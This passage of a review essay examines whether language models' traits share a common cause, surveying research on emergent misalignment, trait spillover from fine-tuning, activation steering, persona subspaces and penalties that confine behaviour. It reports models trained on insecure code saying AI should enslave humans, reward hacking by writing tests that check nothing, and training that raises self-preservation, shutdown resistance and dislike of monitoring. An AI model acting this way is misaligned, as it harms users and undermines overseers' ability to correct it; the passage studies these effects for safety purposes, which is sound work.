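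The 61 "test-takers" were 16 models from five families, each run at up to four randomness settings. Grok models gave unsafe responses to up to 28.1 per cent of prompts under some settings, while no other family exceeded 11.8 per cent. A single family that refuses less reliably on all topics could produce much of the first factor. Refusing to help with theft and refusing to help with weapons are also similar behaviours, so a common cause of both might be as narrow as a nuance in human personality.

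### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

Many studies of models' personalities use questionnaires instead of observing behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that post-training made models' answers more stable and strengthened the relations between self-reported traits, often in the same directions as in people. But orderly answers can be misleading. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites evidence that models often agree with contradictory statements, which can distort the usual measures of a scale's reliability.

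Han and colleagues compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks measuring risk-taking, honesty, social bias and sycophancy. About 24 per cent of the relations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, but only 52 per cent of these were in the direction expected from people, which is close to chance. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly increased their self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on their sycophancy.

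This may be too hard a test, since broad traits predict specific behaviours only weakly in people too. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared Big Five questions with questions about specific intentions and attitudes, all asked in the same conversation as the task. Excluding implicit bias, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour, about the same as intentions have in people. Answers to the Big Five questions predicted almost nothing. But the sycophancy result shows that part of the specific questions' advantage can depend on their still being in the conversation.

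Another objection is that human traits may not describe how language models differ. Contreras wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot behaviour, such as unnecessary refusals and disclaimers. The models' answers gave five factors that replicated well: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests. The average correlation between a model's self-reported score and its rated behaviour was only .09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at .40, though with 25 models even this could be due to chance. The correlation for guardedness was −.14, although people rated it more reliably than any other factor. A factor analysis of questionnaire answers can therefore find stable dimensions that are poor predictors of what models do.

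The mismatch is a problem for the persona selection model. If one character produced both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour, the two should usually agree. A defender could reply that characters, like people, can be wrong about themselves, or that a questionnaire brings out a different character from an ordinary request. The account allows for the second possibility, since context affects which character appears. But the more the character changes with context, the less the character can explain why behaviours in different contexts go together.

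## What else changes when a model is trained on one trait

Researchers can test whether a language model's behaviours share a cause by training one behaviour and measuring the others. Emergent misalignment is the best-known result of such an experiment.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. The requests didn't mention security, and each answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Some of the trained model's answers said that AI should enslave humans,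 and others praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. With the more capable GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50 per cent, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Models did not become broadly misaligned when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example as teaching material. Betley and colleagues suggest that whether a model becomes misaligned depends on the intention its training examples imply, which fits the persona selection model.

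As another control, Betley and colleagues tested models trained to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but didn't become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models typically still refused harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to harmless ones. These results are harder to reconcile with a single cause, because if one underlying badness produced both compliance with harmful requests and malicious answers, training either should have raised both.

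The effect also depends on the form of the question. The insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in Python code. In a second experiment, the training data were number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, with many numbers such as 666. Misalignment was strongest when the questions had the same format as this training data. These results fit the persona account only if the format affects which character the model adopts.

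Betley and colleagues also tested a Qwen model every ten steps during training. The versions trained on secure and insecure code began to write different code before step 40, but their preference for misaligned answers diverged only after about step 40. We would expect this order if the coding habit caused the misalignment. However, training acts directly on the coding habit, so it might change first even if both have a common cause.

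### Looking for the cause inside the model

Emergent misalignment also changes how models describe themselves. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, and then on the correct answers (*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*). The table shows the averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

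| Measure | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of responses | .71 | .43 |
| Choice of harmful intentions | .92 | .09 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | .62 | .14 |

All three measures had been near zero in the original models. Across 15 models, including some trained on code, they correlated with one another at between .79 and .90, and Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that they reflect one underlying state. The rise in all three after training supports this conclusion. The retraining results don't, because retraining removed most of the harmful intentions but left the responses more than half as harmful as before. The largest model recovered almost completely, so this gap between intentions and responses comes mainly from the two smaller ones.

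Steering is a more direct test because it can change a suspected common cause without training any particular behaviour. Nobody knows how to do this with extraversion in people. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after harmful training and found that it had strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, among others. Strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering the misaligned models returned them almost to normal. This is strong evidence that one internal variable can affect many behaviours. But several different features had this effect, so the common cause may be a group of features.

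Researchers disagree about how general such variables are. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained on different narrow data sets change along nearly the same internal direction. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that no general misalignment direction transfers across misaligned models, and that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. The paper describes it as ordinary generalisation that depends on the training data.

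### Raising 24 traits one at a time

Emergent misalignment is one case, which researchers noticed because it was alarming. Hunter and colleagues instead raised 24 traits one at a time and measured all the others each time. They used a small Qwen model, its base version before post-training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

They raised each trait in up to four ways: a system prompt, eight example answers placed in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning with the trait score as the reward. This gave 240 runs, but they dropped 24 because the targeted trait had barely changed. They also tried to lower seven of the traits by supervised fine-tuning.

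The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B when researchers raise A:

spillover(A → B) = score*_B*(model after raising A) − score*_B*(original model)

The score for B is an average over at least 100 test questions:

score*_B* = average of ln[(s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)] / σ*_B*

Here s is an answer's grade from 0 to 100, ln is the natural logarithm, and σ*_B* is the standard deviation of the logarithms across questions and versions of the model. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 98 adds 1.52 before the division by σ*_B*, while a rise from 50 to 58 adds 0.32.

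The median spillover mentioned earlier was 0.27 times the change in the targeted trait. This figure ignores the direction of each change, so random variation adds to it. But runs with a larger effect on the targeted trait also tended to have more spillover (a correlation of .45), which random variation alone wouldn't explain.

### What predicts the spillover

Hunter and colleagues then tested how well different methods predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and observed spillover.

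| Prediction based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | .71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | .58 |
| Average effect of training on other traits | .58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | .42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without a given theory | about .35 |
| Training on neutral examples | .34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | .32 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | .24 |
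| Spillover in the opposite direction | .18 |

The agreement between models shows that spillover isn't random. But all three models learned from the same example answers, so the shared pattern could come from the examples. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated search to find 6,575 small data sets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader wouldn't expect. For example, one set of answers to everyday questions made a model apologise repeatedly when criticised. Although the search used only one small model, 72 per cent of the data sets had their intended side effect on all five other models tested. Ye and colleagues conclude that side effects are largely properties of the data.

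Comparing training methods also implies that at least one of them changes something besides the targeted trait, as a fat-handed training course does in people. If other traits responded only to the targeted trait, it shouldn't matter how researchers raised it. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each gave fairly consistent results across models, with correlations of .71 and .63. If the two methods had the same true effects, their results should therefore correlate at roughly .65, but the correlation was only .42.

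To predict the effects from human psychology, Claude matched the models' traits to human ones and used the known correlations between those human traits. The result, .32, shows that the models somewhat resemble people. However, Claude did at least as well when it could use any method, so the human correlations added nothing to its general judgement. The predictions from human psychology worked best for effects on traits such as narcissism and power-seeking, and failed for self-preservation, which has no close human equivalent.

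The three factors that Hunter and colleagues found in their altered copies were much the same for all three models:

- The first combines narcissism (with a loading of .86), claims of superintelligence (.85), risk-taking (.83), power-seeking (.81) and sycophancy (.73).
- Agreeableness (.88) and caring about the user (.83) load on the second, with punitiveness at the opposite end (−.68).
- The third combines honesty-humility (.92), cooperation (.78) and rule-based ethics (.75).

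Every model scored at least .92 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical loadings, compared with .58 for the best matches in shuffled data. The factors account for about half of the variation. These results are evidence against a single good-to-bad dimension, though each factor could still have its own common cause. The factors also don't simply reproduce human traits. Narcissism and honesty-humility correlate at about −.40 in people but belong to separate factors here.

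The number of factors also depends on which runs are included. With only the runs that raised a trait by supervised fine-tuning, the usual test supports just one or two factors. Because the models again shared their examples, finding the same factors three times is weaker evidence than it would be with three independent sets of examples.

### Drift

Much of the spillover has little to do with the targeted trait. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and estimate it for each trait as the average change when training targets a different trait. Drift alone predicts the spillover from supervised fine-tuning at .58. In the post-trained Qwen model, training on other traits lowered caring about the user by 0.99 on average, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 and claims of sentience by 0.72.

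These changes mostly moved the model back towards its base version. Across the 24 traits, this drift correlated at .88 with the difference between the base and post-trained models. Hunter and colleagues suggest that further fine-tuning undoes some of the character that post-training created. Drift is a common cause of many changes, but it reflects how developers trained the model and doesn't show that the traits belong together.

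The researchers also trained each model on examples meant to show no particular trait, to check whether any training has this effect. Traits moved in similar directions, but by less. For instance, compliance with harmful requests rose by only 0.15. So fine-tuning in general explains only part of the drift, and the rest may come from something the trait examples have in common.

Some of the drift could be towards the habits of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote most of the trait examples. In an earlier version of the experiment, a Llama model trained on neutral answers written by a Qwen model became more like that Qwen model, with a correlation of .90 across traits.

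Ye and colleagues found what looks like drift in a different set of behaviours. They gave researchers 64 of their data sets and had designed only eight of them to produce resistance to shutdown, but 67 per cent of the 64 increased it. Ye and colleagues suspect that the training made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers or standard refusals.

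### Cooperation and compliance

In Hunter and colleagues' study, supervised fine-tuning on cooperation lowered both agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52, averaged over the three models. It also raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. These were the study's most surprising effects. Cooperative people tend to be kind, so if models were like people in this respect, a more cooperative model would also become more agreeable and caring.

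A single underlying kindness can't explain this pattern, because it would have to increase and decrease at the same time. A narrower cause might explain part of it. If the examples taught the models to go along with whatever someone proposes, the models would both cooperate more and comply more with harmful requests. But this wouldn't explain why the models also became more punitive.

Drift may explain much of the result. In the post-trained Qwen model, training on other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, two-thirds of the 0.84 rise for cooperation. Caring fell by an average of 0.99 in that model, more than the 0.52 attributed to cooperation. These comparisons are rough because the cooperation figures are averages over three models, but researchers should subtract drift from them, as they subtract the control group's improvement in a trial.

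Training on other harmless-looking traits also had unwanted effects. Risk-taking raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.65, rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. Each effect was positive in all three models, so an unlucky run in one model can't fully explain it.

### Models that claim to be conscious

The largest effect of this kind came from training models to claim sentience, which raised self-preservation by 1.10. James Chua and colleagues had studied such training in *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), and *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) summarises their results. Models fine-tuned on text in which they claimed to be conscious also expressed sadness about shutdown, disliked having their reasoning monitored, wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, and claimed to deserve moral consideration. None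 of these preferences appeared explicitly in the training text. The effects were largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models.

The persona selection model can explain this, since conscious characters in stories usually don't want to die. But the preferences could also follow directly from the belief, because something that believes it is conscious has a reason to care about being switched off. This would resemble the logical links in a personality network. The spillover had limits, as the models stayed cooperative and helpful on practical tasks.

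*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Models trained on the reactions of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor took on the beliefs behind those reactions, and the beliefs then affected unrelated tasks. For example, after being told that an answer was wrong, models with a negative belief were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop than models with the positive counterpart. The beliefs were weaker but still present when the models answered as ordinary assistants. A belief of this kind is a common cause of several behaviours, but it is much narrower than a whole character.

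Ishikawa and colleagues ran a related experiment with a better control for drift. They rewarded five small models for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness, and trained a second copy of each with the rewards reversed. Comparing the two copies removes the changes that both kinds of training produce. They repeated everything with five random seeds. The remaining differences were small. The models trained to express feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on a test of truthfulness, but gave correct answers 0.2 to 1.6 points more often when users offered their own opinions. Large changes in how a model talks about itself can therefore leave other behaviour nearly unchanged. The experiment can't show whether claims of feeling lead to self-preservation, because the training rewarded self-preservation directly.

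### Does the influence run both ways?

If two traits affect each other equally, raising either should change the other by the same amount. Hunter and colleagues tested this by using the change in trait A when a model was trained on trait B to predict the change in B when a model was trained on A. The prediction worked fairly well for reinforcement learning (a correlation of .56) but poorly for supervised fine-tuning (.18).

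Training on one trait can change another with little effect in the reverse direction. Supervised fine-tuning on honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly the fall predicted from human psychology. But training on narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08, compared with a predicted 0.60, and training on power-seeking lowered it by 0.04, compared with a predicted 0.74. Similarly, raising spitefulness increased compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43, but training on narcissism or power-seeking hardly changed spitefulness.

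A one-way network explains such results easily. A common cause explains them less easily, but they don't rule it out. Suppose A and B have loadings of .80 and .40 on one underlying trait, and training works only through that trait. Raising A by 1 then requires raising the underlying trait by 1.25, which raises B by 0.50. Raising B by 1 requires raising the underlying trait by 2.50, which raises A by 2.00. The two effects differ fourfold, even though A and B don't influence each other directly. If training on A changes B but training on B doesn't change A, a common cause can explain this only if training on B left the underlying trait unchanged. Training on narcissism, for example, might have taught the models to boast without changing any underlying trait.

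Drift can also create false asymmetry. Suppose every kind of training raises compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, but only training on cooperation changes cooperation. Raising cooperation then appears to increase compliance, while raising compliance leaves cooperation unchanged, although neither affects the other. This could be one reason symmetry fails mainly under supervised fine-tuning, where drift is a strong predictor. Drift was not among the three best predictors for reinforcement learning.

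The ends of the scale cause a similar problem. A model that almost never seeks power can't seek it much less, so training that should reduce power-seeking will seem to have no effect. This may be why *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found only minor effects on power-seeking and most other indicators, even though risk-taking and power-seeking load on the same factor in Hunter and colleagues' study. Hunter and colleagues left the comparisons most affected by this limit out of the symmetry test. The limit also probably doesn't explain the honesty-humility result, because narcissism training could have lowered honesty-humility unless the models already scored close to zero on it.

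Chance is harder to rule out. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Fine-tuning on honesty-humility also failed to raise that trait in the post-trained Qwen model, so the evidence that raising it affects narcissism comes from two models. Ye and colleagues found that some of their data sets no longer produced a side effect when they repeated the training on the same model.

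An answer written to display one trait also shows hints of others, and more runs wouldn't solve this problem. Hunter and colleagues graded every example answer on the other traits too, and replaced questions whose answers differed clearly on more than one unintended trait. This removes only the hints that a grader can detect. When Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read data sets and pick a behaviour each would produce, they were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Researchers would need several independently written sets of examples for each trait to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of its examples. If honesty-humility itself reduces narcissism, every set that raises honesty-humility should also reduce narcissism.

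## Whether one trait in a model can be changed alone

Examples of one trait usually contain signs of others, so training on examples is an imprecise way to change a single trait. Researchers can instead change a model's activations directly, or add something to the training that keeps other behaviour from changing.

### Removing and adding a persona

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) came closest to manipulating a common cause. The experiments used an open-weight Qwen model, which processes text in a series of layers and represents a piece of text at each layer as a list of 5,120 numbers, called activations. To find the part of the list that depends on who is speaking, Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as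 careful and cautious. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from the description.

Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains, including code and sports, and kept the main directions along which the activations differed, which together form a subspace. The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 51 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent for random ones, and most of the overlap lay outside a similar subspace for writing style. Nadaf measured this before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't have created the persona subspace.

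Removing the subspace means subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along it:

h′ = h − Σ*ₖ* (h · v*ₖ*)v*ₖ*

Here h is the list of activations, each v*ₖ* is one of the persona directions, and h · v*ₖ* is how far the activations extend along it. Nadaf did this at three layers throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the harmful advice.

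| Experiment | Broadly misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace during fine-tuning | 0.0%, down from 27.7% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Block weight updates along the subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% with no block |
| Add the subspace to the original model | up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random direction |

When Nadaf added the subspace in increasing doses, misalignment rose from zero to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of the answers stayed coherent. At the highest of these doses, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned model on seven of eight standard questions.

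A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine the activations. In the control experiment in the second row of the table, Nadaf prevented training from changing certain weights in the direction of the persona subspace, and this made no difference. This is probably because the original model already has weights that write to this subspace. Training only has to change what reaches those weights, which it can do by adjusting weights in other directions. A common cause in the activations therefore needn't correspond to one place in the weights. However, the comparison isn't exact because the two experiments trained different sets of weights.

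Adding the subspace shows that one small group of internal variables can produce many kinds of bad behaviour. Steering experiments by Vetter and colleagues had already suggested this, but the features used in them came from a comparison with misaligned models.

The removal result is harder to interpret. In the one-factor model, holding the trait fixed still leaves each item's specific part free to change. If the persona is the common cause, the model should have learned to give bad advice in the training domain without becoming bad elsewhere. But it didn't learn the bad advice either, and the share of answers that followed the narrow lesson fell from 90 per cent to zero. Perhaps giving reckless advice in one domain is just one expression of the reckless persona, with almost no specific part of its own. Or perhaps the removal blocked the lesson itself, leaving nothing to spread. Nadaf acknowledges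 that the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent a bad character at all.

Misalignment may have fallen because removing the persona subspace disturbs the model more than removing a random subspace, which normally carries very little of the model's activity. Nadaf didn't run a control that removed a subspace carrying as much activity. The persona subspace also overlaps with the direction that represents the ordinary assistant, but misalignment still fell to zero when Nadaf left that overlap in place.

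The timing of the removal also matters. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. Either the trained model can express its misalignment without the subspace, or removal works less well after training. All of these results come from one model.

Nadaf also tested a prediction of the persona selection model. If training examples are evidence about a character, bad advice on four topics should be stronger evidence than the same amount on one. Models trained on four topics gave misaligned answers 26.9 per cent of the time, and models trained on one topic averaged 15.4 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability of misaligned answers, supported the prediction. The result reversed when Nadaf also took the probability of good answers into account, so the evidence for the prediction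 is weak.

### Directions that overlap and directions that don't

A persona subspace affects many behaviours at once. To change only one, researchers look for a separate steering vector for each trait. If the vectors are at right angles, it seems that adding one should not change the other traits.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) found that the directions for the Big Five traits overlap. They found each direction by comparing a model's activations for texts high and low in that trait, then applied principal component analysis to the five directions. In four models, three components accounted for 93 to 96 per cent of the variation among the directions. Five directions at right angles would already give 75 per cent, so the overlap is smaller than these figures suggest, but the traits still share much of their internal representation.

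Bhandari and colleagues then fitted all five vectors into the three shared dimensions. Five directions can't all be at right angles in three dimensions, so steering one trait also moves the activations along the directions for others. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 0 at right angles, 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. For these five, its typical size must be at least .41.

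Researchers could separate two vectors by removing from one whatever it shares with the other, but this weakens steering. If the cosine is *c*, a push of the same size moves the activations only √(1 − *c*²) times as far along the original direction. That is 91 per cent as far when *c* is .41 and 60 per cent when it is .80. A stronger push could make up the difference, but strong pushes make a model's writing less fluent. Even ordinary steering towards extraversion lowered one Llama model's accuracy on a reasoning test from 84 to 78 per cent.

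By contrast, Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made vectors for five traits of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as web search, and found that no two had a cosine above .09. Yet each vector made the model ask the user for help less often. The table shows the effects over 50 tasks, in standard deviations.

| Vector | Not asking the user | Using other tools | Length of the run |
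|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 |

Yap concludes that the vectors mainly change one shared disposition to act rather than ask. The measure is crude, though, because a model that stops using tools altogether never asks the user either, and so counts as independent. This may explain the results in the last two rows, since the persistence and risk-taking vectors shortened the runs and didn't clearly increase the use of other tools. Oddly, the deference vector made the model less deferential.

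The other three vectors did make the model do more by itself, but in different ways. With the autonomy vector at this strength, 48 per cent of tool calls ran code, while 88 per cent were web searches with the tool-use vector at a higher strength. The vectors therefore had a broad effect in common as well as specific ones, as the combined models of personality allow.

The near-zero cosines also need caution, because most of the vectors came from different layers, where the same direction may mean different things. Only the tool-use and risk-taking vectors came from the same layer, and the risk-taking vector was one of the two that mostly suppressed behaviour.

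### Why angles don't settle the matter

Even perfect right angles would not guarantee separate effects. For a small push, the change in a behaviour is roughly

change = α × (g · v)

where v is the steering vector, α is the size of the push, and g lists how strongly the behaviour responds to each activation. The angle between two steering vectors doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose a model has only two activations, *a* and *b*, and its willingness to act without asking is 0.7*a* + 0.7*b*. One vector raises *a* and another raises *b*. They are at right angles, but both make the model equally more willing to act.

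Correlations between behaviours depend on how the activations vary across a population of models. If one behaviour depends only on *a* and another only on *b*, steering can change either one alone. The two behaviours will still correlate across companies' models if developers who raise *a* also tend to raise *b*.

A direction can also predict a trait without causing it. Yap could tell from the activations whether a prompt called for risk-taking about as accurately as whether it called for eager tool use, but the risk-taking vector only made the model act less, while the tool-use vector changed how it acted. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used the Big Five scores of 406 fictional characters to find directions with little overlap between traits. These directions detected traits well and could change which statements about extraversion the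 model chose from a list, but they had little effect on longer answers.

Two other studies report more success at changing traits separately. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a vector for each end of each Big Five trait. Adding the "outgoing" vector and subtracting the "compassionate" one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. But some vectors for different traits overlapped, such as "nervous" and "careless", perhaps because writers often describe anxious people as inattentive.

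Adding several vectors together can make a model incoherent. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* addresses this by creating each new vector from activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. The resulting model was high in extraversion and neuroticism, low in agreeableness and close to neutral on the other two traits, and the paper describes the control as nearly independent. However, the researchers had adjusted the strength of each vector to reach this profile. If the extraversion vector also raised agreeableness, a stronger push towards low agreeableness could have hidden this. A better test would change the strength of one vector, keep the others fixed and measure all five traits.

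### Giving the bad behaviour an excuse

Steering has to continue for as long as someone uses the model, whereas training changes the model itself. Several training methods try to stop a change from spreading. One is inoculation prompting, which Daniel Tan and colleagues and Nevan Wichers and colleagues described in 2025. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out afterwards. Bad behaviour on request is weak evidence about the character, as with insecure code that a user has asked for.

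Nadaf found that a prompt of this kind weakened the push towards broad misalignment in the first step of training. A scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the effect, so the meaning of the prompt matters. But Nadaf didn't check whether the difference lasted until the end of training. The model may also still show the unwanted behaviour when given a prompt like the one used in training. Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers.

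### Distance from the default persona

Inoculation prompting suggests that the context of training affects how far a behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more generally. It proposes that a model's default persona, the assistant it plays without a system prompt, also influences its other characters. Training in a context close to the default should therefore change behaviour everywhere, while training in a distant context should change it mainly there.

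They fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. For each behaviour they used 15 system prompts, one at a time, which gave 120 trained models. Before training, they compared the average activations under each prompt with those under the default. After training, they measured

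narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The further a prompt was from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour learned under it spread. This correlation averaged .72 in the Qwen model and .59 in the Llama model. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

Ordinary similarity between prompts could explain part of this. If the default lies near the middle of all the prompts, a prompt close to it is also close to most of the others, and behaviour might spread between similar prompts without any shared persona. To go beyond correlation, Zhao and colleagues used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. They then trained three of the four behaviours (goblins, sycophancy and reward hacking) under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero for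 reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

This is good evidence that distance from the default matters, but it isn't the only influence. As a control, Zhao and colleagues aligned two unrelated prompts with each other, which hardly changed the mentor's distance from the default. Narrowness for sycophancy still fell to 16.9, so some of the drop seems to come from the extra training.

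### Penalties on other behaviour

If changes to the default persona carry a behaviour into other contexts, holding that persona still should confine the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues did this with a penalty. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired answers. They minimised

loss on the training examples + D(original, trained)

where D measures how much the trained model's answers under the default prompt differ from the original model's. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to an answer. If the two models agree, D is zero. If a question has two possible answers and training lowers the probability of the first from 90 to 50 per cent, D is 0.37.

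The penalty mostly confined reward hacking to the prompt used in training, without reducing it there. Without the penalty, a Qwen model trained on reward hacking under the "helpful assistant" prompt hacked 69 per cent of the time under that prompt and 70 per cent under others. With it, the rates were 74 and 11 per cent. In a Llama model, the rate under other prompts fell from 87 to 25 per cent.

The same idea had a different effect in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on programming problems where it could get full marks by writing its own test that checked nothing. The table shows, in per cent, how often the model used this loophole and how often it solved the problems.

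| Training | Hacking, default prompt | Hacking, prompt forbids it | Solved, default prompt | Solved, prompt forbids hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 43.3 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary | 41.8 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 44.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 23.3 | 39.1 | 40.0 | 37.8 |
| Penalty on change under the training prompt | 0 | 0 | 42.0 | 39.6 |
| Penalty on change under the default prompt | 0 | 0 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

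Inoculation prompting reduced hacking only partly, with results that varied widely between runs, and it lost the improvement in problem-solving. Penalising change under the training prompt stopped the hacking, but mostly by stopping the model from learning. Only the penalty under the default prompt prevented hacking and kept the gains, although these were just a few points. It also cut hacking to 0.2 per cent under the training prompt, so it kept the model from learning to hack rather than confining the hacking to that prompt.

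In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues used a similar penalty to prevent emergent misalignment. When they penalised changes in a model's answers outside the harmful domain, the model could learn the harmful behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. But the broadly misaligned solution was more efficient and more stable, which is why ordinary training tends to produce it.

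A model with one broad cause and one narrow cause shows why. Suppose bad medical advice depends on a general badness F and on something specific to medicine, N:

bad medical advice = 0.8F + 0.6N

The smallest change that raises bad medical advice by 1 is to raise F by 0.8 and N by 0.6, for a total size of √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1. If bad financial advice also depends on F with a loading of 0.8, it rises by 0.64 without being trained. If a penalty keeps F fixed, training can still raise bad medical advice alone, but N must rise by 1/0.6, or 1.67, which makes the change two-thirds larger.

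### Training only the last layers

A simpler method is to limit which parts of the model can change. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one topic and measured how often they gave it on others. They found that the two rates follow a regular pattern:

z(other topic) = *a* + *b* × z(training topic)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. The slope *b* measures how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, hardly changed the slope. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less.

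Restricting training to three neighbouring layers did change the slope. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was .63 when only the first three layers could change and .37 when only the last three could. Suppose *a* is −0.5 in both cases, a made-up value. A model that gave unsafe medical advice 90 per cent of the time would then give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 62 per cent of the time with the steeper slope and 49 per cent with the shallower one, so the spread would be smaller but much of it would remain.

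For sycophancy, it made almost no difference which layers changed. Flattery spread to other topics nearly as strongly as it was learned. Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why depth matters for unsafe advice. Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and the steering slopes showed no consistent trend with depth. Both results count against the obvious explanation, that late layers lie beyond the point where the model represents unsafe behaviour in general.

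### Whether isolation counts against a common cause

Successfully changing one trait alone rules out the claim that training a behaviour must change the whole character, but it is not evidence against a common cause in general. A language model can learn to give bad medical advice through N while F stays the same, just as the shy man can learn to enjoy parties without becoming more extraverted.

If training changes one trait alone by penalizing changes in other behaviour, that isn't evidence against a network, because the penalty can offset one trait's influence on the others without removing the link between them. Similarly, if someone pours water into one of two connected tanks and drains the other fast enough, the second tank's level stays steady even though water still flows between them.

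How hard it is to isolate a trait is more informative. If two behaviours had nothing in common, penalising one should not make the other harder to learn. Soligo and colleagues found that the narrow solution was less efficient, which suggests that harmful behaviours in different domains share something inside the model. This could be a persona or a more limited habit of giving harmful answers.

If researchers held a proposed common cause fixed and the other behaviours still changed, that would be evidence against it. Nadaf mentions two earlier attempts to do this. One penalised movement along the direction for a trait, but training produced the same effect through other directions. Another penalised internal features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned when the model went through the training data a second time. Those particular variables therefore can't be the only way training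 changes the other behaviours. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace completely, the protection lasted through a second pass, but the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow lesson, so the result leaves the question open.

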